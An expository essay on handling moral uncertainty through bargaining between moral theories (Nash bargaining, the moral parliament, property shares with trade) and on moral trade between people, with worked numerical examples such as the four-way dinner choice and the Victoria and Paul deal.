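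If Jenny treats the two choices separately, each has only two options, and under the model she should toss a coin for each. The four combinations are then equally likely, and each theory gets 0 on average. If she treats them as one choice among four combinations, she can fund extinction work and let the two die, which gives each theory 9. This works like a deal between two politicians who each give way on the issue they care less about. If the fallback is each theory's worst outcome on the Pareto frontier, −10, both theories gain 19, and this combination is the bargaining solution at any credence from 5 to 95 per cent, so someone with only 10 per cent credence in common-sense morality would still refuse to kill.

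The model can therefore account for stakes, as long as they are measured within each theory. It uses how much the killing matters relative to the donation according to a single theory, and never compares the importance of the killing across theories.

But the answer now depends on how Jenny frames her situation, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the *problem of small worlds*. The only framing that isn't arbitrary would cover every choice of her life in one plan, and nobody can deliberate that way. A usable rule should give roughly the same advice about a small piece of someone's life as about a larger one, but under the small framing here, Jenny may have to toss a coin to decide whether to kill someone.

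### Getting the units from the options

With the numbers in Jenny's table, maximizing expected choiceworthiness also leads to the package, whether she considers the choices together or separately, because funding extinction work wins by 0.5 × 19 − 0.5 × 1 = 9 and letting the two die wins by the same margin. This calculation assumes a common unit for comparing the theories, which critics say does not exist. Some defenders respond by constructing one from the spread of each theory's utilities.

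The best-known proposal is *variance normalisation*, which Cotton-Barratt developed with William MacAskill and Toby Ord. It rescales each theory's utilities so that their variance (the average squared distance from the mean) over some set of options is the same for every theory, then averages the rescaled utilities, weighted by credence. A simpler version equalizes the distance between each theory's best and worst options. Both methods prevent a theory from getting more influence merely because its numbers are bigger.

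The choice of options then matters a lot. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of Abdullah, who has four grant applications and is torn between two forms of utilitarianism.

| Application | All animals count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease of humans and some animals | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

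Nobody should fund the rat research, but including it can change which of the other options wins. If Abdullah has equal credence in the two theories and leaves it out, variance normalisation favours the disease project. Including it greatly increases the spread of the utilities in the first column, so rescaling shrinks the differences between the other three options in that column, and cash narrowly wins.

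Nash bargaining makes the same switch if the fallback is each theory's worst outcome. Without the rat research, the fallback is (10, 0), and the disease project has gains of 5 and 9, while cash gives the first theory no gain. Adding the rat research lowers the fallback to (−50, 0), so the products of the gains become 60 × 10 = 600 for cash and 65 × 9 = 585 for the disease project. The remedy for both approaches is to set the units or the fallback using only options on the Pareto frontier.

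Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat the small-worlds problem as an objection to bargaining but not to expected choiceworthiness, which gives the same verdicts on separable issues whether they are considered singly or together. That is right once the units are fixed. But if Jenny normalises afresh in each choice, she loses the information about which choice matters more. At 60 per cent credence in utilitarianism, she would then fund extinction work and also kill the one to save the two. If she normalised over all four combinations, she would let the two die. A defender of expected choiceworthiness can normalise over all possible options instead of those at hand, but then has to say what counts as a possible option.

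### Splitting a budget

James, the donor torn between poverty and animal welfare, might well want to give something to each. Suppose that every pound does as much good as the last, so that giving a share *x* of his budget to poverty and the rest to animals is worth *x* on the first theory and 1 − *x* on the second. If he has 60 per cent credence in the first theory and the units are comparable, moving the whole budget from animals to poverty adds 0.6 to expected choiceworthiness and subtracts 0.4. To maximize expected choiceworthiness, James should therefore give everything to poverty. Under Nash's rule, with each theory's worst outcome as the fallback, he should instead maximize *x*^0.6 × (1 − *x*)^0.4, which means giving 60 per cent to poverty and 40 per cent to animals.

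Many donors feel strongly drawn to splitting, which seems to count in the model's favour, but the model rates a split no higher than having James spin a wheel that gives the entire budget to poverty with a 60 per cent chance and to animals with a 40 per cent chance. The theories' expected utilities are 0.6 and 0.4 either way, and the product depends only on those utilities. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split would be just as content with the wheel, and infer that the model has not captured what draws people to splitting.

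The indifference comes from assuming that the good done rises in proportion to the money. In the fund example, where the second party's utility is the square root of its share, an equal-weight Nash split gives utilities of 0.667 and 0.577. A lottery in which each party's chance of winning the whole fund equals its share in that split gives expected utilities of 0.667 and 0.333. If James's theories resemble that example, the model ranks the split above the lottery. But then expected choiceworthiness can also recommend splitting, because the first pounds given to a cause do more good than the last.

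A second example shows more exactly what the model is averse to. Maximizing the Nash product amounts to adding up the logarithms of the gains, here weighted by credence, and since a logarithm rises more and more slowly, a loss to one theory hurts more than an equal gain to the other helps. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this *moral risk aversion*. Suppose one act gives two equally credible theories utilities of 2 and 1 if a coin lands heads, and 1 and 2 if it lands tails. Another act gives them 2 and 1 either way. With comparable units, both acts have an expected choiceworthiness of 1.5. With a fallback of zero, the weighted Nash products are 1.5 and 1.41, so the model favours the act with the coin. (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt print 0.58 and 0.5, which are the base-2 logarithms of these figures.)

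Yet whichever way the coin lands, one theory ends up with 2 and the other with 1, exactly as under the alternative. The model protects each theory's average payoff across possible outcomes, but not the payoff it actually gets. As a result, an act that will end either wonderfully or terribly by every theory's standards can look as safe as one that will go fairly well by all of them.

One defence of the wheel is that if thousands of donors in James's position used it, their donations would divide about 60 to 40 anyway. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt reply that this turns a question about one person's uncertainty into one about coordinating many people. Greaves adds that people also like to spread their donations when they are unsure only about the facts, such as which of two charities is better run, and the Nash approach gives no reason to hedge in those cases.

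The model's ranking of lotteries also violates independence, an axiom of expected utility theory that rules out ranking a lottery between two equally good options above both of them. At equal credence, giving everything to poverty and giving everything to animals both have a Nash product of zero, because one theory gets nothing, but a coin toss between them scores 0.5. This distinguishes Nash bargaining from every form of expected choiceworthiness, although the two are closely related. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* classes the Nash solution as a "collective normalisation", because in any given problem some choice of units makes the Nash outcome at least tie for the highest expected choiceworthiness. In James's case, these units make all divisions tie, and Nash's rule picks one of them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt do not treat the violation of independence as an objection in itself, since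 any real alternative to expected choiceworthiness must break one of the axioms.

### When a theory with 1 per cent credence decides

Bargaining resists fanaticism better than expected choiceworthiness does, but how well depends on the fallback. Let a mainstream theory have a credence of 0.99 and a fringe theory 0.01, with subscripts 1 and 2. The mainstream theory favours option A and the fringe theory favours option B. Lotteries between A and B are also available. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that the Nash solution is B, with certainty, when

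*p*₂ / *p*₁ > [*u*₁(A) − *u*₁(B)] / [*u*₁(B) − *d*₁] × [*u*₂(B) − *d*₂] / [*u*₂(B) − *u*₂(A)].

The left side is 1/99. For the right side, suppose that each theory assigns 1 to its favourite option and 0 to the other, and that failure to agree is worth 0 to the fringe theory, the same as A, but −*D* to the mainstream theory. The condition then reduces to 1/99 > 1/*D*, so B wins outright if *D* is more than 99. The mainstream theory would have to rate disagreement as so much worse than B that the difference between A and B is trivial by comparison, and a human negotiator in that position would also accept almost anything.

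For smaller *D*, the chance of B is (1 + *D*)/100. This is 1 per cent when the fallback consists of worst outcomes (*D* = 0) and rises to 50 per cent when *D* is 49. With a random dictator as the fallback, the chance is always 1 per cent. The fringe theory can also do well if the fallback already suits it. If it would get 0.6 without a deal, any agreement must give it at least 0.6.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt leave open whether the condition holds in cases that worry people. It does not hold in Heiyau's case if the fallback is doing nothing. According to the theory that insects feel nothing, helping them is no better than doing nothing, so *D* is again 0 and the insects get a 1 per cent chance.

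Kaczmarek and colleagues argue that Nash bargaining is not fanatical because multiplying one theory's utilities by ten does not change the solution. This answers the worry that a theory could win just because its numbers are large, but it does not rule out fanaticism that comes from a bad fallback. Every fraction in the condition compares utilities within a single theory, so multiplying that theory's utilities leaves the fraction unchanged.

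It is also unclear how much resistance to fanaticism is desirable. Someone almost certain of consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter, may still be right to refuse to kill one person for a slightly greater good, because they have a slight suspicion that killing is deeply wrong. If they have 1 per cent credence in the prohibition and bargaining is applied to this two-option choice alone, it would give them only a 1 per cent chance of refusing. Nick Beckstead has argued that any rule that avoids fanaticism must at some point reject an arbitrarily large increase in the prize because it comes with a minute drop in the probability of success. He calls this timidity, which is also uncomfortable to accept.

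Greaves points out a different problem, which arises if the legislator has even a little credence in a theory that values all outcomes equally. That theory can gain nothing over the fallback, so its factor in the product is zero for every option, and the model gives almost no guidance. Leaving such theories out would fix this, but a theory with even the faintest preference between outcomes would still have to stay in with its full weight, because under independence of scale a faint preference is treated the same as a strong one. Expected choiceworthiness with a common unit handles both cases, since a theory on which little matters adds little to the total.

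### Which approach is better

In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively ranked bargaining below at least one version of expected choiceworthiness because of problems with small worlds and the wrong kind of risk aversion. They thought fanaticism was the most plausible reason to resist this conclusion. The version they published in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy* in 2024 is more even-handed. In the abstract, they report that the bargaining model behaves in many of the ways people had hoped, but so does expected choiceworthiness with units taken from the theories' own structure. They say that which approach is better is an open question.

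They had not solved the small-worlds problem. In the published version, as quoted by Kaczmarek and colleagues, they still call the choice between a smaller and a larger framing "problematic". The most likely reason for the softer verdict is that expected choiceworthiness shares so many of bargaining's problems. Greaves notes in her slides that both approaches are sensitive to what one takes the full set of options to be, though there she rates bargaining slightly lower, if anything. Given the arguments above, the open verdict is more reasonable when theories have no common unit. When they do have one, bargaining discards information the person has, and expected choiceworthiness is better unless its fanaticism is intolerable. Two versions of utilitarianism that disagree only about which animals are sentient plausibly have a common unit.

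The main replies have tried to improve the bargaining model. Plant's *Wheeling and dealing* (2022), a response to the draft, gives each theory a share of the person's resources in proportion to her credence in it. Kaczmarek and colleagues build on this by defining the fallback as what the theories would do with their separate shares. James then splits his budget because neither theory can offer the other anything better, so the wheel is no longer equally justified.

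Choices that cannot be divided remain awkward. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss a bystander with 10 per cent credence that she should push a man in front of a trolley to save two others. One of them finds a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of pushing him plausible, while another finds it wildly unattractive. They offer an alternative in which she does whatever the bargain makes most probable. This removes the lottery, but where there are only two options and no deal to make, it amounts to following her favourite theory and likewise ignores the stakes.

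Their answer to the small-worlds problem is *decisionism*, the view that a person's options are the plans she can decide on at the time. No one can settle a whole life in one decision, but Jenny can easily decide about the killing and the donation together, so she should take the package that gives each theory 9. This is a principled way to choose a framing, and it gives the right answer in her case.

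The result is less clear when the choices come one after the other. Suppose Jenny adopts the package on Monday and sends the money to extinction work, then has to choose on Tuesday between killing one and letting two die. If she considers Tuesday's choice afresh, only two options remain, and the model's solution is to toss a coin. The theories' expected utilities are then 9.5 and −0.5. The half of the deal that favours utilitarianism has been carried out, but there is an even chance that the half favouring common-sense morality will not be. Two people could have made promises on Monday, but Jenny has to treat her own plan as binding. The model gives her no reason to do so, because it takes into account only the options still open and a fallback.

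## Giving moral theories votes or property

Unlike the theories in the Nash model, the delegates in Bostrom's imaginary parliament vote after bargaining for one another's support on various issues. Ordinary majority rule would make the bargaining pointless for a minority. If the legislator who is undecided about embryo research has 60 per cent credence in the permissive theory, that theory gets sixty of her hundred delegates, who can pass "no limit" without offering the other forty anything.

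Bostrom's remedy was to have the delegates believe that a lottery would decide, with each motion's chance of passing equal to its share of the votes. Newberry and Ord call such a lottery *proportional chances voting* and make it the core of their version of the moral parliament.

### One vote in the parliament

On the earlier numbers, each theory rates its own favourite law at 1, the other theory's favourite at 0 and the 14-day limit at 0.7. If all the delegates vote for their favourite, they expect a 60 per cent chance of no limit and a 40 per cent chance of a ban. That is worth 0.6 to the permissive side and 0.4 to the prohibitive side, so both do better by voting for the 14-day limit. The minority can bargain because each of its votes adds a percentage point to the chance of a ban, and the majority would make concessions to avoid that.

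A real lottery would sometimes pick an option that almost nobody supported, so Newberry and Ord let the motion with the most votes pass while the delegates still believe that a lottery decides. Members of a real parliament would soon notice the deception, but these delegates are imaginary, so a theorist can stipulate that they don't.

The deception does no harm when every vote goes to the same motion, as here, but it can cheat a minority when the votes stay divided. Suppose the legislator has 80 per cent credence in the permissive theory. Without a deal, the sides expect 0.8 and 0.2, so the majority will not give all its votes to a limit worth 0.7. Both sides still gain from any deal that gives the limit between 29 and 66 votes and the rest to no limit. The Nash solution, with credences as weights, gives the limit 36 votes. The prohibitive delegates accept this because a 36 per cent chance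 of the limit is worth 0.25 to them, more than the 0.2 they expect without a deal. But the motion for no limit then wins by 64 votes to 36, and they get nothing. Had they negotiated 51 votes for the limit, it would have passed. Newberry and Ord do not say how delegates divide the gains from a deal, which in this case determines whether the limit passes.

### Dinner with four theories

Newberry and Ord's own example is Kira, who has to order dinner and divides her credence among four theories.

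| Theory | Delegates | Pork pie | Linguine with clams | Lentil curry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare counts | 40 | best | second | worst |
| Vertebrates count too | 30 | very bad | best | slightly worse |
| All animals count | 10 | very bad | very bad | best |
| Never eat pork | 20 | forbidden | allowed | allowed |

If Kira followed her favourite theory, she would order the pork pie. The linguine is the dish most likely to be permissible, at 50 per cent. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would most plausibly choose the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it.

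The delegates may be able to make a better deal. Suppose the human-welfare theory assigns a value of 1 to the pork pie, 0.8 to the linguine and 0 to the curry. The twenty no-pork delegates do not mind whether linguine or curry wins, so they can offer to vote for linguine instead of curry if the forty human-welfare delegates give up pork. Linguine then wins by 90 votes to 10, and the expected value for the forty rises from 0.64 to 0.72. The ten delegates who care about clams have nothing to offer on this motion that would prevent the deal.

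Curry becomes more likely if the parliament is considering other motions at the same time. The human-welfare delegates care little about one dinner and might concede it in return for votes on something else. The verdict therefore depends on how many decisions the parliament considers together, which Newberry and Ord leave to common sense.

Taking decisions one at a time can also lead a person to choose in a cycle. Suppose three equally credible theories rank three options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. In pairwise votes, two thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Someone who followed these votes would pay a little to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, and would end up with A again after paying for three swaps. Newberry and Ord regard this as a major theoretical defect. A single session covering her whole life would avoid the problem,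 but nobody could work out the result.

Many other details of the parliament remain open, and changing its rules can turn it into one of the rival approaches. If the largest party has absolute power, the parliament becomes "my favourite theory". If honest delegates score every option and the highest total wins, it becomes expected choiceworthiness. Newberry and Ord concede that specifying the parliament fully might be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government.

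### Shares of the budget

Plant and Lloyd give moral theories property instead of votes. In Plant's internal bargaining, each theory gets a share of a person's money and time in proportion to her credence in it. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* (2022), Lloyd develops the idea into an economic model in which the theories' representatives own their shares and may trade them.

Lloyd's main example is a banker who gives away most of what she earns. She has 60 per cent credence in a theory that favours global health and 40 per cent in one that favours helping future generations by fighting climate change. On each theory, a dollar is worth 5 units if it goes to the favoured cause and 1 if it goes to the other. If those units are comparable between the theories, maximizing expected choiceworthiness would mean giving everything to health, just as it meant giving James's whole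 budget to poverty.

Weighted Nash bargaining would again give a 60/40 split if both theories value money in proportion to its amount. But if the health theory is risk-averse, and its utility is the square root of its share, health gets 50 per cent when the fallback is a random dictator and 43 per cent when the fallback is each theory's worst outcome. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory's attitude to risk should reduce the money its cause receives. Under the property rights approach, neither representative can offer the other anything better than separate spending, so the banker gives 60 per cent to health and 40 per cent to climate whatever the theories' attitudes to risk.

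### When trade changes the split

Now add a third charity, which provides clean cooking stoves that reduce both disease and emissions. If both theories value a dollar spent on stoves at 4, the banker's options are worth the following per dollar:

| Use of the money | Health theory | Future theory |
|---|---|---|
| 60% health, 40% climate | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Everything to stoves | 4 | 4 |

Both theories gain from switching, so the representatives make a contract. Kaczmarek and colleagues use the ordinary Nash solution to choose between contracts, and under that solution the banker gives everything to stoves.

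Trade can help even if stoves are less valuable than this. A dollar to health and a dollar to climate are together worth 6 to each theory, so moving both dollars to stoves benefits both theories whenever stoves are worth more than 3 a dollar. If stoves are worth 3.2 a dollar, spending the whole budget on them would leave the health theory below the 3.4 it can get alone. The Nash solution is then 19 per cent to health, 81 per cent to stoves and nothing to climate.

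The case for trade is even stronger when the two causes undo each other. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a donor torn between a theory on which creating happy people is good and one on which it is gravely wrong. Donations to a fertility charity and a contraception charity would cancel out, but malaria nets have some value on both theories. If she finds the theories equally likely, she should give everything to nets. Plant suggests that a theory with £1,000 might refuse to deal with an opposed theory that has only £1. But the two could still each move £1 to nets, since those pounds would otherwise cancel out.

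Theories can also trade time for money. Lloyd gives the example of Kathleen, who is choosing a career and where to donate. If one theory mainly favors her doing climate research and the other mainly favors giving money to health charities, the climate theory can use its share of her wealth and wages to buy some of the other's share of her working hours. She then does more climate research than her credence in the climate theory alone would suggest, and gives all her donations to health charities.

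Lloyd proposes setting the terms of such trades with a rule called *Position Maximin*. The rule chooses among the efficient deals that leave no theory worse off than separate spending would. For each theory, a deal's score is the fraction of these deals that the theory ranks no higher. The rule picks the deal whose lowest score is highest. With stoves worth 4, it gives 13 per cent to health and the rest to stoves.

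The rule uses only rankings, so it can include theories that focus on the worst case, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt had to leave out. However, its answer depends on how one measures the range of deals. Lloyd has to assume, for example, that hours are a more natural measure of time than the logarithm of hours.

### Choices that cannot be divided

Some choices cannot be divided among theories, such as whether to push a man in front of a trolley. For these, Lloyd gives each theory a lottery ticket, with a chance of deciding equal to the credence in that theory, and lets the theories' representatives make contracts before the draw.

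Kaczmarek and colleagues show how this can produce a compromise. Ten giraffes are trapped in one shaft of a flooding mine and twenty canaries in another. Blocking either shaft saves every animal in it and drowns those in the other. If both stay open, six giraffes and twelve canaries survive. One theory counts a canary as much as a giraffe, the other a quarter as much. A fair draw between blocking one shaft and blocking the other is worth 15 to the theory that counts them equally and 7.5 to its rival. Leaving both shafts open is worth 18 and 9, so both representatives promise to do that whoever wins. (Kaczmarek and colleagues print 16 and 8, which do not match the numbers of survivors but lead to the same choice.)

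The method proposed in *Resolving moral uncertainty with randomization* would miss this deal because it includes no bargaining. A person using it follows each theory in a share of cases equal to her credence in that theory, and a random draw determines which cases.

If there is no deal to make, as with the trolley, the owner of the winning ticket decides. This is easier to accept when there are many small choices, each with its own draw. If the banker had ten equal grants that she could not split, Lloyd would hold a separate lottery for each grant. Health would receive six on average, and the chance of one cause getting all ten would be under 1 per cent.

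### Debts between theories

Many useful trades involve a favour now and repayment later. Plant imagines another diner torn between a theory that allows eating meat and one that condemns it. The permissive theory could agree to a salad in return for more charity work later. If it insisted on the meat instead, the other theory might refuse to help later, when that help mattered more.

Such deals work only if the person honours them after one side has already benefited, and under the Nash model Jenny had no reason to do so on Tuesday. Lloyd proposes going back over all her choices so far and asking what the representatives would have agreed to if she had always had her present credences and evidence. If her credences and evidence haven't changed, the package still binds her on Tuesday, and she lets the two people die instead of tossing a coin.

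But her credences may change. In one of Lloyd's examples, a person has equal credence in two theories and twice receives 100 units of a resource. The first allotment matters more under one theory, and the second matters more under the other. The result is worth 750 by each theory's standard if they spend their shares separately, but 1,100 if each controls the whole allotment that matters more under it. If the person's credence in the theory that controlled the first allotment then rises to 90 per cent, Lloyd's method gives the other theory control of only about half the second. He defends this by arguing that past credences should not govern present choices. That seems right when someone has abandoned a view because she now thinks it false.

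It is less convincing when only the evidence has changed. In another of Lloyd's examples, one theory gives up control of 50 units now in return for control of 25 extra units later if a windfall arrives, which has a 20 per cent chance of happening. When the windfall arrives, the person recalculates as though it had always been certain, and the 25 extra units shrink to 5. Lloyd describes the original deal as a kind of insurance, but insurance is useless if the payout is recalculated after the event as though the event had been certain.

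### Who owns what, and why

Splitting a theory into two versions doesn't affect how much property its supporters own or how many delegates it has in parliament, but it can affect how theories divide the gains from trade. Kaczmarek and colleagues use the unweighted Nash solution and say that its difference from the weighted solution is unimportant for their purposes. With stoves worth 3.2, however, counting the health theory as two identical versions with 30 per cent credence each raises health's share from 19 to 22 per cent, because its gain now enters the product twice. The weighted solution, which uses credences as exponents, gives 21 per cent whether the theory is counted as one version or two. The approach can therefore avoid this problem, but only by using credences both to assign property and to divide the gains.

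A deeper objection is that the approach assumes proportionality instead of deriving it. Kaczmarek and colleagues acknowledge building it in as the default when resources are divisible. They defend it as a common intuition and note that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy appears to divide its spending among worldviews proportionally. Lloyd considers whether the intuition is a bias like one seen in investors. Those offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four fifths of their money into bonds, while those offered the reverse put four fifths into stocks. He replies that his intuition about moral uncertainty survives reflection much better than any intuition about spreading investments.

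He also argues that moral theories, like people with conflicting wants, compete for scarce resources, and that a market, with property and free trade, is an elegant way to settle such conflicts. But a market does not determine who should own what at the start. People can earn property and are wronged when somebody takes it, whereas a false theory loses nothing if a donor ignores it. A 60 per cent credence in a theory is a reason to think it is probably true, but giving the theory a right to 60 per cent of the budget requires a further argument.

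The comparison with property gives odd results when a theory is indifferent. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a man who has saved a few thousand dollars for a car and could give the money to a malaria charity instead. He mostly believes the common-sense view that giving is optional, but has some credence in Peter Singer's view that he ought to give. They conclude that he may give only the share matching that credence and spend the rest on the car. This spares him the extreme demands of expected choiceworthiness. But if the common-sense view is indifferent between giving the money and keeping it, giving everything is better according to Singer's view and no worse according to the common-sense one. The efficiency axiom that Kaczmarek and colleagues take from Nash would then require him to give it all.

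Proportional shares are therefore best seen as one of several possible fallbacks. They are attractive mainly because they naturally lead to splitting a budget and leave room for deals.

### Software versions

In 2021, Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman built a version of the parliament for reinforcement learning, in which software agents learn by trial and error. In their simulated trolley problems, an agent for each theory had a budget of votes proportional to the credence in that theory and learned when to spend them. This combination of votes and property worked poorly. Putting more people on the track did not give more influence to the theory on which numbers matter, and the agents could miss good compromises. Ecoffet and Lehman then tried rescaling the theories' votes by variance, as in variance normalisation.

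The research organisation Rethink Priorities launched its *Moral Parliament Tool* in 2024 for people deciding how to allocate money. Users choose how many delegates to give each worldview, which includes a moral theory, values and an attitude to risk. The tool estimates how highly each delegate would rate a charitable project from the size of the project's effects and how far those effects promote what the delegate values. Users can then compare the results of Nash bargaining, proportional shares with trade, expected choiceworthiness, and several voting rules.

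In one application, two of the voting rules chose shrimp as the single group to help. Rethink Priorities presents this as a proof of concept and warns that it rests on contentious assumptions, including about how likely various animals are to be sentient. A different estimate of shrimp sentience might affect the result more than a different voting rule. In *Moral Parliament Tool extensions for donor advising*, the organisation also says that some donors may not know how to state their credences.

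Recent AI systems that consult several moral theories mostly combine or rank their verdicts. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) ranks theories by priority, so a lower-ranked theory has nothing to trade for a concession. *MET* (2026) has a language model select a method for handling moral uncertainty, such as reasoning within one framework or maximizing expected value. *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (Yaacov, 2025) describes a system by Dubey and colleagues that scores each action from five moral perspectives and combines the scores. Yaacov objects that the scores affect how the system pursues its goal but not whether it should pursue that goal. His alternative, a system that would construct and weigh moral arguments, is an untested conceptual design. None of these systems gives theories votes or resources that they can trade, so even good results from them would not be evidence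 for a parliament or a market.

Combining scores can also produce results that no bargain would. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that a theory's weight should depend on the situation. Consequentialism, for example, assumes that an agent can tell what its actions will cause, which is often false. They show that weighting theories this way can violate the weak Pareto principle, under which an option that every theory ranks highest should win. Suppose a consequentialist theory scores two actions at 9 and 8, and a duty-based theory scores them at 4 and 3. If the effects of the better action are hard to foresee, consequentialism might get a weight of 0.2 for that action and 0.8 for the other, with the duty-based theory getting the rest. The totals are then 5 and 7, so the action that both theories rank lower wins. Representatives free to make a contract would reject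 this result, since both would gain by switching to the other action. Szabo and Modgil regard the problem as only apparent, a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses in the combined data.

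## Trade between people with different moral views

People who hold different moral theories can make real deals, whereas theories in one person's mind can trade only metaphorically. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) introduces the idea with two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian because of how much animals suffer on modern farms. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty, does not think animals matter morally, and eats meat mostly because it is convenient. They agree that he will give up meat and she will give 1 per cent of her income to the poor. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the deal makes the world better.

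Ord defines *moral trade* as any trade that is possible only because the parties' moral views differ. One side's motive can be purely selfish, so it would also be moral trade if Victoria paid a stranger to stop eating meat. In *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, Pelc (2025) gives a real example. In 1987, Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount, and Bolivia set up protected areas in the Amazon in return. More than 140 such swaps have followed.

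### The range of acceptable terms

Invented numbers can illustrate how much room Victoria and Paul have to bargain. Suppose a year without meat is as bad for Paul as losing $60, and he would pay 50 cents to have someone else give a dollar to the poor. Victoria would pay $400 for him to go without meat for the year. She also cares a little about poverty, so giving a dollar to the poor is only as bad for her as losing 80 cents. If Paul gives up meat for the year and Victoria gives *t* dollars to the poor in return, he gains 0.5*t* − 60 and she gains 400 − 0.8*t*.

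| Victoria's donation | Paul's gain | Victoria's gain |
|---|---|---|
| $120 | 0 | 304 |
| $310 | 95 | 152 |
| $400 | 140 | 80 |
| $500 | 190 | 0 |

Victoria and Paul both prefer any donation between $120 and $500 to no deal. The Nash solution is $310, halfway between these limits. If Victoria earns $40,000, the 1 per cent in Ord's story is $400, which is acceptable to both but better for Paul than the Nash solution. Victoria's concern for the poor widens the range, because without it she would give at most $400.

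People who directly oppose each other can trade too. Ord imagines that Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against a gun-control bill and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. If the donations would cancel out, both would rather send the $2,000 to Oxfam. They may still prefer this if each thinks their own campaign uses money twice as well as the other. Each then values the two political donations together at a net $500 to their own side, so the deal is better as long as a dollar does more than a quarter as much good at Oxfam as at their own campaign.

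### Two problems of trust

Victoria cannot see what Paul eats when she is not there, so she needs what Ord calls *factual trust*, which is confidence that the other side will keep its promise. Since either friend can end the arrangement, each has a reason to be honest so that it continues. Strangers could put down deposits that they lose if they are caught cheating. If cheating would save Paul $60 worth of inconvenience and Victoria had a 10 per cent chance of catching him, his deposit would have to be more than $600.

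Pelc models the temptation to cheat in a deal between a Democrat and a Republican, who each have $100 to give. A dollar to a person's own party is worth γ to that person, a dollar to the other party −γ, and a dollar to a neutral charity α. Without a deal, the party donations cancel out and each person gets 0. If both give to the charity as agreed, each gets 200α. Someone who cheats while the other side is honest gets 100γ + 100α, which is more than 200α if γ is larger than α. Pelc concludes that the deal is less attractive to stronger partisans. In these formulas, however, an honest deal is worth 200α to everyone, and stronger partisanship increases only the reward for cheating.

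A person's moral theory can affect how far others should trust them. Ord points out that, under most forms of consequentialism, a person should break a moral trade if nobody could enforce it and their reputation was safe. Someone who thinks that breaking promises is always wrong is a safer trading partner.

The other problem is *counterfactual trust*, or confidence that the deal changes what the other person does. Conduct that would not have happened without a deal is often called *additional*. If Paul was about to become a vegetarian anyway, Victoria's money buys nothing for animals. Suppose each friend thinks there is an even chance that the other would have acted the same way without a deal. This halves the expected benefits, so the most Victoria will give falls from $500 to $250 and the least Paul will accept rises from $120 to $240. If both put the chance at 60 per cent, the limits become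 $200 and $300 and no deal is possible, even if neither would in fact have acted that way without one.

Deposits and contracts don't help here, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the deal. Even Paul may not know what he would have eaten in five years' time. Ord therefore thinks moral trade is easiest over short periods, between friends or people of known character. Rebecca faces the same problem with a stranger. A supporter of gun control who had always meant to give to Oxfam could pretend to be planning a political donation, and so divert Rebecca's $1,000 without changing their own plans.

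Larger markets have had mixed success. In the US presidential election of 2000, websites matched supporters of Ralph Nader in closely contested states with supporters of Al Gore in safe ones. Each voted for the other's candidate, which gave Gore votes where they could decide the result and helped Nader towards the 5 per cent he needed for federal funding. Thousands of people used these sites, although the secret ballot meant they could not check how their partners voted. Repledge, a site for cancelling out political donations, appeared before the 2012 election but never completed a trade. Ord suspects that unresolved legal questions were the reason, while Pelc reports that the regulator eventually approved the plan and the founder lacked money.

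### Paying people to do their duty

Victoria thinks Paul ought to give up meat without any reward. Paying him may therefore seem wrong, since he would profit from having behaved badly and would do the right thing for the wrong reason.

Ord replies that societies routinely give people non-moral reasons to behave well, for example by threatening murderers with prison. A person who objects to eating meat because animals suffer should also see some value in reducing that suffering, whatever the motive. Ord adds Aristotle's point that people become just by doing just things, so good conduct that starts as a trade could become real virtue. Trading could also weaken people's moral motives. In an experiment that Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini published in 2000, day-care centres in Haifa began to fine parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, and this continued after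 the fines ended.

In *Moral Market Design*, Krauss defends payment when the seller sees the conduct as morally neutral. Paul eats meat only for taste and convenience, and people let money outweigh reasons like these whenever they take a job. Krauss thinks people should not let money outweigh moral reasons, so his defence is a poor fit for Rebecca, who believes her donation to the gun-rights campaign would do good. Justifying payment in her case requires the further argument that Christopher's donation would cancel hers.

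Payment also creates an incentive to misbehave. Someone who thinks animals have no moral value might start eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay him to stop. Ord accepts that this could destroy a good part of the gains in some areas, but expects buyers to stop making offers if the offers do more harm than good. This expectation seems too optimistic when there are many buyers, because a vegetarian who makes one successful deal may never learn how much extra meat strangers eat in the hope of a similar offer.

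Most people seem less troubled by such trades than philosophers might expect. In 2024 Pelc asked 2,244 Americans whether they would redirect a hypothetical $100 donation to a charity if an opponent did the same. Eighty-six per cent accepted when the donations were intended for political parties, and 73 per cent when they were intended for groups for and against abortion rights. Asked for their main concern, 27 per cent in the party case named distrust of the other person, while 18 per cent said either that people should not make deals over beliefs or that they would be betraying their own. In the abortion case, 23 per cent named distrust and 29 per cent named one of the two moral objections.

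These figures probably overstate how many people would trade, because nobody had to give up real money. People with stronger views, who are the most likely to donate, were also less willing to trade. Reading about vote-trading in Congress made people less willing to accept the deals, although Pelc had expected it to make them seem more normal. *Moral Trade Under Polarization*, Pelc's later abstract of the research, adds that trading may itself make people more tolerant of their opponents.

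### When both sides can have most of what they want

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how much moral trade could achieve in a far richer future. They expect advanced AI to solve much of the problem of factual trust by making contracts reliable, and to search for deals that people would miss. The gains could then be enormous if groups want different things from the same resources.

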